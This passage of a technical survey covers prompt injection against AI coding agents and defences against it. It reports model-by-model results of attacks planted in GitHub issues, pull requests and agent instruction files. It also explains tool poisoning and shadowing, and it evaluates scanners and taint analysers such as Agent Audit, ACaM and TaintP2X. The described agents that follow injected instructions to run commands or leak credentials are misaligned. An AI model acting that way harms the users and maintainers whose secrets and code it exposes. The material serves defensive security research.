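| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the billing attack, which asks the agent only to keep working, which is not forbidden. Six of the nine models refused every other attack in issue or pull request text, but four of those six obeyed an instruction file. Wording does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers rephrased two attacks ten times each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, every version worked in the instruction file and none worked in the pull request text.

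The same two file attacks worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. On Hugging Face, one of them also worked from the pull request text, so the platform affects the outcome too.

Researchers already knew that instruction files were a risk. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid 314 different attacks in rule files for the coding editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers often download such files from public collections. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks made the editor run an unauthorised command, depending on the editor and model. The developer had to adopt the file first, and had also allowed the editor to run commands without asking. In a build pipeline, the file arrives with the pull request and takes effect before anyone has accepted it.

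Models may be getting better at resisting these files. The newest Claude and GPT models in the table refused both attacks, although the newest Gemini obeyed both. With only two attacks per model, this is weak evidence of a trend. Isbarov and colleagues also told GitHub and the model vendors about the flaws before publishing, so some of these results may already be out of date. Meanwhile, the agents' software has begun to load other kinds of file, including custom commands and tools, and each could become another way in. (Skill packages carry similar instructions, but someone has to install them.)

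### Defences in the workflow

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several changes to the workflows, using the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five harmless review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the job's token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
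| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| First three changes and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first change is a one-line setting that stops the standard step for copying the repository onto the machine from leaving the job's token on the disk, as it does by default. The agent may be able to read the token there. Restricting tools stops the agent from running the commands that find and print a credential, but it doesn't prevent a manipulated review, which involves no commands. Removing Markdown files stops attacks through the instruction files tested, which used that format, but it also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer.

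The trusted-authors setting got a perfect score because all nine attacks in the test came from outsiders. It stops the agent from automatically reviewing outsiders' contributions, though reviewing them is often the reason for having the agent. It would not help against a bad instruction file that a maintainer had already accepted. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before.

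### Checking the workflow file

Several of these weaknesses are visible in the workflow file. A static check on the file has to determine who can start the job, which text from outsiders enters the prompt, which secrets and permissions the job holds, and whether a person approves the result. The schematic workflow below, which uses invented names for the agent and its settings, is unsafe on all four counts.

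```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: write
  issues: write
jobs:
  triage:
    steps:
      - id: agent
        uses: example/coding-agent
        with:
          api-key: ${{ secrets.AI_KEY }}
          allowed-users: "*"
          tools: shell, read, write
          prompt: |
            Suggest a label for this issue.
            ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
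      - run: add-label "${{ steps.agent.outputs.answer }}"
```

Anyone can start this job by opening an issue, and both the title and the body go into the prompt. The job's token can change the project's code, although labelling an issue doesn't require that. Nobody reviews the agent's answer before the last line uses it. GitHub also pastes the answer into that line's command before the shell reads it, so part of the answer could run as a separate command.

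The corrected version separates reading from acting.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
jobs:
  suggest:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'ready-for-triage'
    permissions:
      issues: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.answer }}
    steps:
      - id: agent
        uses: example/coding-agent
        with:
          api-key: ${{ secrets.AI_KEY }}
          tools: read-issue
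          prompt: Suggest a label for issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
  apply:
    needs: suggest
    environment: maintainer-approval    # waits for a person
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - uses: example/apply-label
        with:
          issue: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          label: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
          allowed: bug, question, documentation
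```

The job now starts only when someone with permission to label issues adds a particular label. The agent can read the issue but has no shell and cannot change anything. A second job, with no agent, applies a label if it is on a fixed list and a maintainer approves.

The prompt now contains only the issue's number, but the outsider's text still reaches the model because the agent uses that number to fetch it, and the text enters the context as a tool result. The correction works mainly by limiting what injected instructions can make the agent do, which is at worst to suggest the wrong one of three labels.

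### Tools that automate the check

sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* automates the second question. It finds steps that use a known AI agent and raises an alarm if their prompts contain text that an outsider controls. It treats an issue's number as safe, so it would flag the first workflow above and pass the second. The scanner zizmor has a rule for tokens left on disk. Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes an audit guide that also covers who can start the job and which tools the agent has. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends zizmor together with CodeQL, GitHub's own code scanner.

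Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured how accurate this kind of check can be. Their tool, TaintAWI, applies taint analysis to workflow files, as other tools do to an application's source code. It traces text from fields that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, to two kinds of sink. One is the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the other is a later command that uses a model's answer, like the last line of the first workflow above. If outside text enters a prompt, TaintAWI treats everything the model writes in response as untrusted too. Finally, it drops any path already blocked by an effective restriction on who can start the job. It does not count a prompt instruction to ignore injections as a restriction.

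The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that use AI. They checked each of its 519 alarms by hand and judged 496 to be real, a precision of 95.6%. Without its last step, TaintAWI would have raised 881 alarms. In 419 of the 496 cases, a later command used the model's answer, so even a model with no tools can be a risk. GitHub's template for summarising new issues had this flaw until February 2026, and 93 of the alarms came from projects that had copied the old version.

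Nobody knows how many vulnerable workflows exist, so the researchers could not calculate recall. They did check 400 alarms that four other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real cases. CodeQL found only 76 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers specified which inputs were AI prompts. But all 496 came from TaintAWI's own alarms, so the comparison was almost certain to favour TaintAWI.

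A confirmed case here shows only that injected instructions can reach the model. The model may still refuse to follow them, as most did in GitInject when the instructions arrived as issue or pull request text. Maintainers should probably block the route anyway, because another model may obey, or the same model may obey different wording.

TaintAWI would probably also fail to detect that an outsider can supply the agent's instruction file, because its sources include fields such as titles, comments and branch names but not the files in a pull request. A simple rule could flag workflows that copy an outsider's branch onto the machine before starting an agent, but it would flag almost every automated reviewer.

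The Cline workflow would have failed on the first two questions, because anyone could start the job and the issue title went into the prompt. Its permissions would have looked fairly safe, since its token could only read the code and edit issues. The publishing tokens belonged to the nightly release job, which had its own workflow file. But the two jobs shared a cache, which any job in the repository can use even if its workflow file never mentions it.

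## Scanning tools and skills before installation: Agent Audit and skill scanners

Installing a tool or skill can add both code and prose to an agent, and both need checking. The code runs with whatever access the agent has. The prose, such as a tool's description or a skill's instructions, enters the context, and the model treats it as guidance. A scanner for ordinary software can concentrate on the code, but a skill with no code can still cause harm because the model may carry out its instructions with tools the agent already has.

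Most skills contain no code. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three public marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. Only 11.8–15.7% of the skills from GitHub and two of the marketplaces included a script, compared with 44.1% on the third marketplace, ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users. Skills without scripts consist of a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with supporting documents. The file explains in ordinary language what the skill is for and how to do the task.

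An MCP server sends the agent only each tool's name, description and expected inputs. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that the model cannot see a tool's code. The model therefore has to choose tools by their descriptions and cannot check whether the descriptions are true.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description that make the agent act against its user. The description enters the context as soon as the software lists the available tools, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could contain an instruction on how the invoice agent should use its email tool. In a related attack, tool shadowing, the attacker gives a tool a name very similar to a trusted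 tool's on another server, so that the model may pick the wrong one.

Tool descriptions can also steer a model towards safer behaviour. Shi and colleagues added warnings about misuse to the descriptions of vulnerable tools and had the model review each planned call before making it. With both measures, the attack success rate on 792 malicious prompts was 0.13%.

A single scan before installation cannot rule out tool poisoning, because the server can later send a different description from the one the user approved, without a new installation. One remedy is to save the approved description and compare it with the current one every time the agent connects. This comparison detects any change but does not show whether the change is harmful, so the new text needs another scan.

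Skills can also change after a scan. Two of the marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly link to GitHub repositories and do not keep copies. If a repository's owner renames their account, someone else can sometimes claim the old name and publish a different skill at the same address. The researchers found 121 skills, in seven repositories, that could be taken over this way. Half of those listed on Skills.sh had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the old account names to protect users and recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies, as ClawHub does.

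### Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner looks mainly for developers' mistakes that would let untrusted text do damage. The tool below, which lets the invoice agent look up a supplier, is open to SQL injection.

```python
@tool
def find_supplier(name: str) -> str:
    """Look up a supplier by name."""
    sql = "select * from suppliers where name = '" + name + "'"
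    cursor.execute(sql)
    return str(cursor.fetchall())
```

Agent Audit applies taint analysis to code like this in five steps.

1. It recognises tool functions by 12 patterns that agent frameworks use to offer a function to the model. Here the pattern is `@tool`. The model will choose the arguments of such a function, possibly after reading a stranger's document.
2. It marks the sources, which include a function's parameters, text returned by a model, and data from web requests. Here the source is `name`.
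3. It builds a data-flow graph, which records how each value depends on others. In this graph, `name` leads to `sql`, and `sql` leads to `cursor.execute`.
4. It looks for sanitizers on the way, such as a parameterised query.
5. It follows the graph outwards from each source to test whether the data reaches a sink, such as a function that runs a database command, a shell command or a piece of text as Python code.

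Agent Audit has separate checks for prompts and configuration. It warns if a program inserts a user's text into the system prompt. It also reads nine formats of MCP settings file and looks for problems such as servers from unverified sources, access to too much of the disk, and missing authentication. One rule detects differences from a saved baseline. Another command connects to a running MCP server and searches its tool descriptions for signs of poisoning, without calling any tools.

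Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90, and one in any other function starts at 0.55. If the path includes a recognised sanitizer, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20.

| Where the sink is | No sanitizer | Recognised sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool function | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| In another function | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 |

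Findings that score below 0.30 are suppressed. Those from 0.30 are informational, those from 0.60 are warnings, and those from 0.92 need immediate action. The supplier lookup would therefore produce a warning, and using a parameterised query would suppress it. More than 20 other adjustments can change the score, for example when the code belongs to a test.

Agent Audit's scoring is quite lenient towards code that contains a sanitizer. Its list of sanitizers includes Python's `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. Checking that a value is a whole number makes it safe to put in a database query, but checking that it is text does not. Under the published scoring rule, either check would reduce a warning's score to 0.18.

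Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on their own benchmark of 22 code samples, in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. The samples include reproductions of published flaws in the LangChain framework, passwords left in files, and unsafe MCP settings. They also ran two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, for comparison.

| Scanner | Vulnerabilities found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
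|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

Bandit's recall seems to be calculated from 37 vulnerabilities, since the paper lists 11 found and 26 missed. Using all 42, recall would be 26.2%. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines in 0.87 seconds, about as fast as Bandit and almost seven times as fast as Semgrep, so developers could run it on every change.

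The large gap in recall is partly due to the choice of test cases. About half of the 42 vulnerabilities are unsafe MCP settings or exposed passwords. Agent Audit has rules for both, while Semgrep found none of the unsafe settings and only one of the exposed passwords. Only three samples cover attacks through the tool supply chain, one each for poisoned descriptions, shadowing and changes from a baseline, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence of how reliably Agent Audit detects tool poisoning.

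Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. If `find_supplier` passed the name to a helper function that ran the query, the scanner would probably still flag the helper, because it treats every parameter as a source. But the finding would start at 0.55 and drop from a warning to an informational finding. Whole-program taint analysis can follow the value across both functions.

### ClawAudit and the agent's own software

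Even a safe tool can cause harm if the agent's own software handles it badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined this software, which they call the runtime. It builds prompts, dispatches tool calls, loads skills, writes to memory and checks permissions. A runtime might, for example, run a skill's setup code before checking whether the user has allowed it. In one published flaw, OpenClaw's runtime copied the working folder's name into the system prompt, so anyone who could name the folder could write instructions there.

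The ClawAudit tool adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL. These are based on 229 security flaws in OpenClaw that became public before April 2026, and were tested on 217 that became public later. On the later flaws, the additions raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The gains were largest for flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code, such as opening a file without checking whether its path leads out of the permitted folder. Recall was lower for incomplete block lists (37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL), because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one.

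These recall figures depend on a lenient definition. ClawAudit was counted as finding a flaw if it raised any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw, even if the alarm concerned something else. This favours rules that fire often. When the researchers scanned the current OpenClaw code, the two versions of ClawAudit raised 3,473 and 3,756 alarms. The researchers checked 25 alarms from each version by hand and judged 3 of each 25 to be real, a precision of 12%. All six real alarms came from narrow rules, and the rules that fired most often produced none in the sample.

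Precision measured on a small benchmark, like Agent Audit's 87%, may not hold on a large project. The two tools have different rules, so Agent Audit might do much better than 12% on a large project. But its 22 samples contain far less harmless code than OpenClaw's 16,433 files, so they offer far fewer chances for false alarms.

### Skill scanners

Scanners for skills and MCP servers face a different problem, because the author may be the attacker. They combine three methods. Signatures are patterns that match known suspicious text or code. Data-flow checks look for dangerous paths that data could take, such as from a password file to the network. A language model can also read the skill and judge whether it seems malicious. Unlike the other two methods, the model can assess what an instruction means, but reading untrusted text also exposes it to injection.

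Cisco's Skill Scanner uses all three, and the language model is optional. Snyk's Agent Scan covers agents and MCP servers as well as skills. It finds installed skills automatically and checks for prompt injection, careless handling of sensitive data, and code that resembles malware, according to *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026).

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) independently tested Cisco's scanner and two general pattern-matching tools for code on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

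| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco without a language model | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

The language model made Cisco's results worse on both measures, but the researchers used Qwen3 8B, a small model that runs locally, and a stronger one might have helped. They counted the version without a language model as flagging a skill if it raised even one alert. Two thirds of the benign skills came from a public list that nobody had checked independently, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct.

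Most false alarms probably have a simpler cause, which is that useful skills do some of the same things as skills that steal data. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a public library of skills for researchers, gives a typical example. Many skills read their own API key and send it to their own service to log in. Three rules in the library's security scan always flag this as suspicious. The scan also produced 449 findings about combinations of skills, one of which flagged nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for passing it on.

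Newer scanners did better in their developers' own tests. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) introduces a scanner that reached 91.0% recall with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on a balanced sample of 1,000 skills, presumably half of them malicious. On another benchmark, its recall was 95.1% and its false-positive rate 7.1%. The difference between the two false-positive rates shows how much the results depend on the choice of benign skills. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for malicious tools more broadly and found that existing methods missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms.

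### How many public skills are malicious?

When Holzbauer and colleagues collected their 238,180 skills, the marketplaces' own security reports flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers compared several scanners on the same two marketplaces to find out how much these figures depend on the scanner. They also ran Cisco's scanner themselves and had GPT-5.3 judge each skill.

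| Scanner | Share of ClawHub skills flagged | Share of Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |

The scanners rarely agreed on which skills were suspicious. Five of them checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one scanner. Most of these, 6,032, were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 were flagged by all five.

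The scanners look for different things, so low agreement between them does not prove that the alarms were false. To check the alarms, Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as high-risk and examined the GitHub repositories they came from. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and code and judged whether the project itself looked malicious. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill.

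The 0.52% is the best evidence so far that most alarms about public skills are false, but it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. The researchers left out ClawHub, which had the highest share of alarms, because its skills have no linked repository. They also counted a skill as suspicious only if it matched its repository and the repository looked bad, so they would miss a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable project. Two reviewers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, but a sample that small is consistent with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%.

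Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier audits that found more than 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub, but these may well be a small share of all skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of all skills on Skills.sh. If 1% of the skills there were malicious and the scanner caught every one, only about 1 in 14 flagged skills would actually be malicious.

### Reading the description and the code together

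Checking prose and code together helps because either can look harmless alone. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that returns a forecast, as described, but also reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. A scanner that read only the description would pass it. A code scanner, meanwhile, has nothing to analyse in a skill made entirely of prose. Reading both can also keep a scanner from flagging a harmless skill, as when the description explains why a script needs an API key.

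Truong-Le and colleagues cite a study of skills that leak passwords and keys, in which 76.3% of cases required analysis of both the text and the program. *MalSkillBench* (2026) presents a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and likewise concludes that a detector has to consider the task, code and instructions together.

However, a mismatch between description and code is a weak sign of malice. Santra and colleagues cite earlier studies that found mismatches in 10–13% of MCP tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a survey of 10,831 MCP servers, counted 3,449 instances in which the description gave the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs. Many of these could be honest mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) avoids accusing individual maintainers because a description can become wrong when the code changes and nobody updates it.

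Truong-Le and colleagues also tested how well a language model can judge a skill by reading all of it. Their own system uses several models to examine a skill, and they varied the evidence they gave it. In some versions, the evidence included the record of a test run in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried out the skill in an isolated environment that blocked harmful actions.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
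|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and test run | 63 | 5 |
| Contents, pattern matches and test run | 68 | 5 |

Reading the contents alone missed about a third of the malicious skills and flagged about a third of the benign ones. The test run helped most, since it recorded what the skill tried to do. Adding only the pattern matches made the system flag so few skills that it missed 52 malicious ones. The researchers did not test the prose and the code separately, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of combining them. It does suggest that reading both is not enough. The first version in the table was also slow, taking a median of more than five minutes per skill.

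### ACaM

A tool with an accurate description and harmless code can still cause a leak when combined with another tool. This example, simplified from one by Santra and colleagues, has two such tools.

```python
STATE = {}

@tool
def get_news(topic):
    """Return headlines for a topic."""
    STATE["language"] = "en"
    STATE["key"] = os.getenv("NEWS_API_KEY")
    return fetch_news(topic, STATE["key"])

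@tool
def sync_preferences():
    """Save the user's preferences."""
    requests.post(PREFERENCES_URL, json=STATE)
```

The first tool needs the key to fetch the news and stores the key in `STATE`, next to the user's language. The second tool sends everything in `STATE`, including the key, to the service that stores preferences. Agent Audit would probably miss this because it follows data only within one function. A scanner that compared each tool with its own description would find little mismatch.

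ACaM ignores the descriptions and works out from the source code what the whole agent is able to do.

1. It divides the program into components, such as tools and the model, and the channels that connect them, such as files, network requests and shared variables. It labels the data in each channel as public, internal or secret. The news key is secret because its name identifies it as a key.
2. It sets up a list of 19 properties to determine for each component, including whether the component can read secrets or run generated code. A language model proposes further properties that are specific to this agent.
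3. Static analysis follows the labelled data. Because `get_news` writes a secret into `STATE`, the label on `STATE` rises from internal to secret.
4. Static analysis settles every property it can. A language model answers the remaining questions, such as whether a condition in the code is a permission check, but cannot change what the analysis has settled.
5. ACaM combines the answers across components until nothing more changes. It concludes that `sync_preferences` may leak a secret because `get_news` supplies one.

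The result is a graph that developers can search for dangerous paths. Building it took 57 seconds and cost $0.77 per agent on average.

Santra and colleagues tested this on 10 real agents and 14 variants to which they had added a hidden leak without changing the descriptions. They scored the properties with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ACaM scored 0.983, compared with 0.934 for its static analysis alone and 0.814 for the best results from language models alone. The models usually identified the secret and where it left the agent, but in 40% of cases they failed to give the full sequence of steps between the two, compared with 7% for ACaM. Dividing the task between static analysis and a language model seems to work, although the researchers designed the leaks themselves.

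ACaM treats every tool as a possible destination for anything that enters the context, because nobody can know in advance which tools the model will call. It records sanitizers but never lowers a label because of one, whereas Agent Audit applies a discount. If ACaM cannot interpret a piece of code, it marks the result as unknown rather than safe. It needs the Python source code, so it cannot analyse a remote MCP server.

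ACaM reported 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection in 43 unmodified agents, about 39 per agent, after a language model had removed the findings it judged false. Most of these show only that the agent reads outside text, which it often has to do. The 123 paths rated critical, which lead to running code or exposing secrets, are more useful to a developer. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code. They also built attacks for ten serious findings and ran them on their own copies of the agents. All ten worked with a small open model, and eventually with Claude Haiku 4.5. In two of them, the agent loaded a tampered file at startup and ran the attacker's code before the model made any decision.

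## Tracing model output to dangerous functions in source code: TaintP2X

Many applications directly run code that a model has written, send its queries to a database, or open the files it names. An outsider who can influence the prompt may therefore be able to influence what the program does. Agent Audit treats model output as an untrusted source, but tracks it only within a single function. In real applications, the model call and the dangerous function are often in different files.

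*TaintP2X*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026, describes a taint analyser that treats everything a model returns as untrusted. The analyser follows this output through the whole program and reports any path on which it reaches a dangerous function without an adequate check. The researchers call this kind of flaw "prompt-to-anything injection" because the harm depends on which function the output reaches. Taint analysers for ordinary software look for the same dangerous functions, but start from what users type in.

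### From the model's answer to the database

The program below is a simplified finance assistant. It has a model write database queries to answer questions about a company's spending.

```python
class Assistant:
    def ask(self, prompt):
        reply = client.responses.create(model=MODEL, input=prompt)
        return reply.output_text

def write_query(question):
    prompt = "Write an SQL query that answers this: " + question
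    return Assistant().ask(prompt)

def run(sql):
    cursor.execute(sql)
    return cursor.fetchall()

def answer(question):
    return run(write_query(question))
```

TaintP2X would analyse it in six steps.

1. It looks for calls to a model, using a list of 97 predefined sources. Of these, 49 are model providers' own interfaces and 48 belong to libraries that wrap them, such as LangChain. Here it finds `client.responses.create`.
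2. It looks for the developer's own wrappers. It extracts the code around each known call and has a language model decide whether the surrounding function passes on the answer. `Assistant.ask` does, so it becomes a source too.
3. It follows the data forwards. `write_query` returns what `ask` returned, and `answer` receives it.
4. It works backwards from 236 sinks, which include functions that run code or commands, query databases, open files and send network requests. `cursor.execute` is a sink and uses the parameter of `run`, so anything that `answer` passes to `run` will reach the database.
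5. It takes the functions that both searches reached, such as `answer`, and checks that the same data connects source and sink. Without this check, it would also flag a function that asks the model for a greeting and then runs a fixed query.
6. It has a language model remove paths that look harmless, based on who controls the prompt and how good the checks along the path are.

In step 6, TaintP2X keeps the path because the prompt contains `question`, which comes from outside the function. It would drop the path if the prompt were entirely fixed text, since an outsider could not change that text.

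This rule works well for programs that send one prompt and use one answer, but less well for agents. An agent could start with the fixed prompt "Process the new invoices" and then read the suppliers' text in tool results. If TaintP2X checked only the starting prompt, it would discard a path that a hidden instruction could use.

The language model also reads the functions along each path and judges whether any check would stop harmful output. The TaintP2X paper describes two applications in which the only flaw was a weak check.

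AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow program ComfyUI, runs Python code that a model writes from the user's description. Its block list of forbidden functions was incomplete, and in the paper's test the generated code created a file on the host machine. The coding tool gpt-engineer lets a model choose which files to edit and was meant to keep every edit inside the project's folder. But it applied this restriction before the operating system had worked out where the path led, so a path could begin in the project folder and end outside it.

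### Tests on known vulnerabilities

In a test by He and colleagues on 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27 (77.1% recall), while two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7. LLMSmith combines simple static analysis with trial prompts to find ways of running code remotely. AgentFuzz runs the agent and has a language model write test prompts, then keeps adjusting them to get closer to a dangerous function.

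However, neither of the older tools could analyse all the cases. LLMSmith does not cover database, file or network flaws, and AgentFuzz cannot monitor the inside of frameworks such as LangChain. The comparison below is fairer because it includes only the cases each tool could analyse. Its figures are counted from the paper's case-by-case results.

| Earlier tool | Cases it could analyse | Found by the earlier tool | Found by TaintP2X in the same cases |
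|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| AgentFuzz | 12 | 7 | 10 |

TaintP2X therefore outperforms LLMSmith mostly because it has broader coverage. Each earlier tool also found two vulnerabilities that TaintP2X missed. TaintP2X found 18 of 22 flaws that let an outsider run code, all four file flaws, four of seven database flaws, and one of two flaws that let an outsider make the server send network requests. The test included no harmless code, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

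### Tests on 4,772 repositories

To measure false alarms, He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a call to a model and a dangerous function, and scanned the 4,772 that had at least 50 stars. They also switched parts of TaintP2X on and off to see what each contributed.

| Parts in use | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow from predefined sources | 79 | 139 | 36% |
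| The same, plus custom wrappers | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| The same, plus review of each path by a language model | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| The same, plus the check on who controls the prompt (full system) | 78 | 36 | 68% |

Looking for custom wrappers added 16 real findings without lowering precision. The language model's review then removed 121 false alarms, but also 10 real findings. The prompt check was much less selective, removing 11 more false alarms and 7 real findings.

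The paper's count of these losses is inconsistent. Real findings fell from 95 to 78, so pruning must have removed 17, but the paper lists only 4 false negatives. It counts the other 13 as false alarms that TaintP2X correctly dropped, without explaining why. Pruning kept 82% of the real findings if all 17 were real, or 95% if only 4 were.

The paper's main result is that TaintP2X found 101 paths in 75 projects. That count matches neither the 78 real findings nor the 114 total findings. One finding could contain several paths, but the paper does not explain how the counts relate, so it is unclear how many of the 101 paths are real, although the paper's conclusion calls them all valid.

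Of the 101 paths, 74 lead to functions that run code or commands. Another 15 lead to files, 9 to network requests, 2 to email attachments and 1 to a database. He and colleagues reported 40 issues to the projects' developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 by publication. The other 33 are not necessarily false alarms, since the developers may not have replied. The researchers did not report the remaining paths, mostly because the project had already documented the risk, the harm would have been small, or the code was only a test or demonstration.

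Relying on a language model for pruning could make the results unstable, so three experts checked 100 of its decisions. They agreed closely with the model (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Repeating the path review with other models gave the same result in over 91% of cases. The remaining false alarms had other causes, such as functions that merely resembled calls to a model and safety checks that take effect only when the program runs.

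### What survives the prompt

TaintP2X starts its trace at the model's output. Determining whether a particular input to the prompt affected that output is harder. For each function call, ordinary taint analysis uses a summary of which inputs can affect the output, which can be derived from the function's code. A model call has no such code to analyse, so the trace breaks at the prompt.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, name this gap after the two kinds of language on either side of it, natural language and programming language. They write a call to a model as

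$$o = M(T[p_1, \ldots, p_n]),$$

where $T$ is the prompt template, $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the values the program inserts into it, $M$ is the model and $o$ is its output. Their method, PRISM, compares each inserted value with an example of the output and assigns one or more of 25 labels. The labels describe what form the output takes, such as prose or code, and how much of the value survives. There are five levels of survival.

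| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | A supplier's name appears in the query |
| The meaning, in other words | A translation |
| The main points | A long document becomes a two-sentence summary |
| A single signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| Nothing | The model ignores the value or refuses the request |

Four of the labels mean that the value has no influence: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. If $N$ is the set of these four labels and $L(p)$ is the set assigned to a value $p$, then

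$$\text{reach}(p) \iff L(p) \not\subseteq N.$$

PRISM treats a value as reaching the output unless all its labels are in $N$. The output counts as untrusted if any untrusted value reaches it.

Xu and colleagues labelled 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from open-source Python applications by majority vote among three models from different companies. Only 7% of the inputs had no influence on the output. This supports TaintP2X's simpler rule of treating every output as untrusted once an outsider can affect the prompt.

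They then tested PRISM on 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous function. Human reviewers had judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could affect what reached the function. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes every time | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model about the whole path | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
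| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM first uses the labels to rule out values with no influence. For the rest, a language model examines only the code between the model output and the dangerous function. The labels can only remove findings, so they cannot explain the higher recall, which probably comes from asking the language model a narrower question. Xu and colleagues did not test the narrower question without the labels, so the labels' contribution is unknown. Their error analysis counts 17 missed cases and 17 false alarms, which would make precision and recall both 84.5%, but none of their four reported results for PRISM matches this.

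The labels come from examples with plausible, ordinary values, which is a bigger problem for detecting injections because a model that ignores an ordinary value might still follow an instruction in the same place. The reviewers judged that an attacker could exploit 4 of the 30 pairs whose labels included "ignored".

PRISM classified all six real OpenClaw vulnerabilities correctly, before and after the developers fixed them. The inserted values in those tests were actual attacks, so the labels recorded how the model responded to them. But refusing one attack doesn't show that the model would refuse a differently worded one.

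### Functions missing from the list

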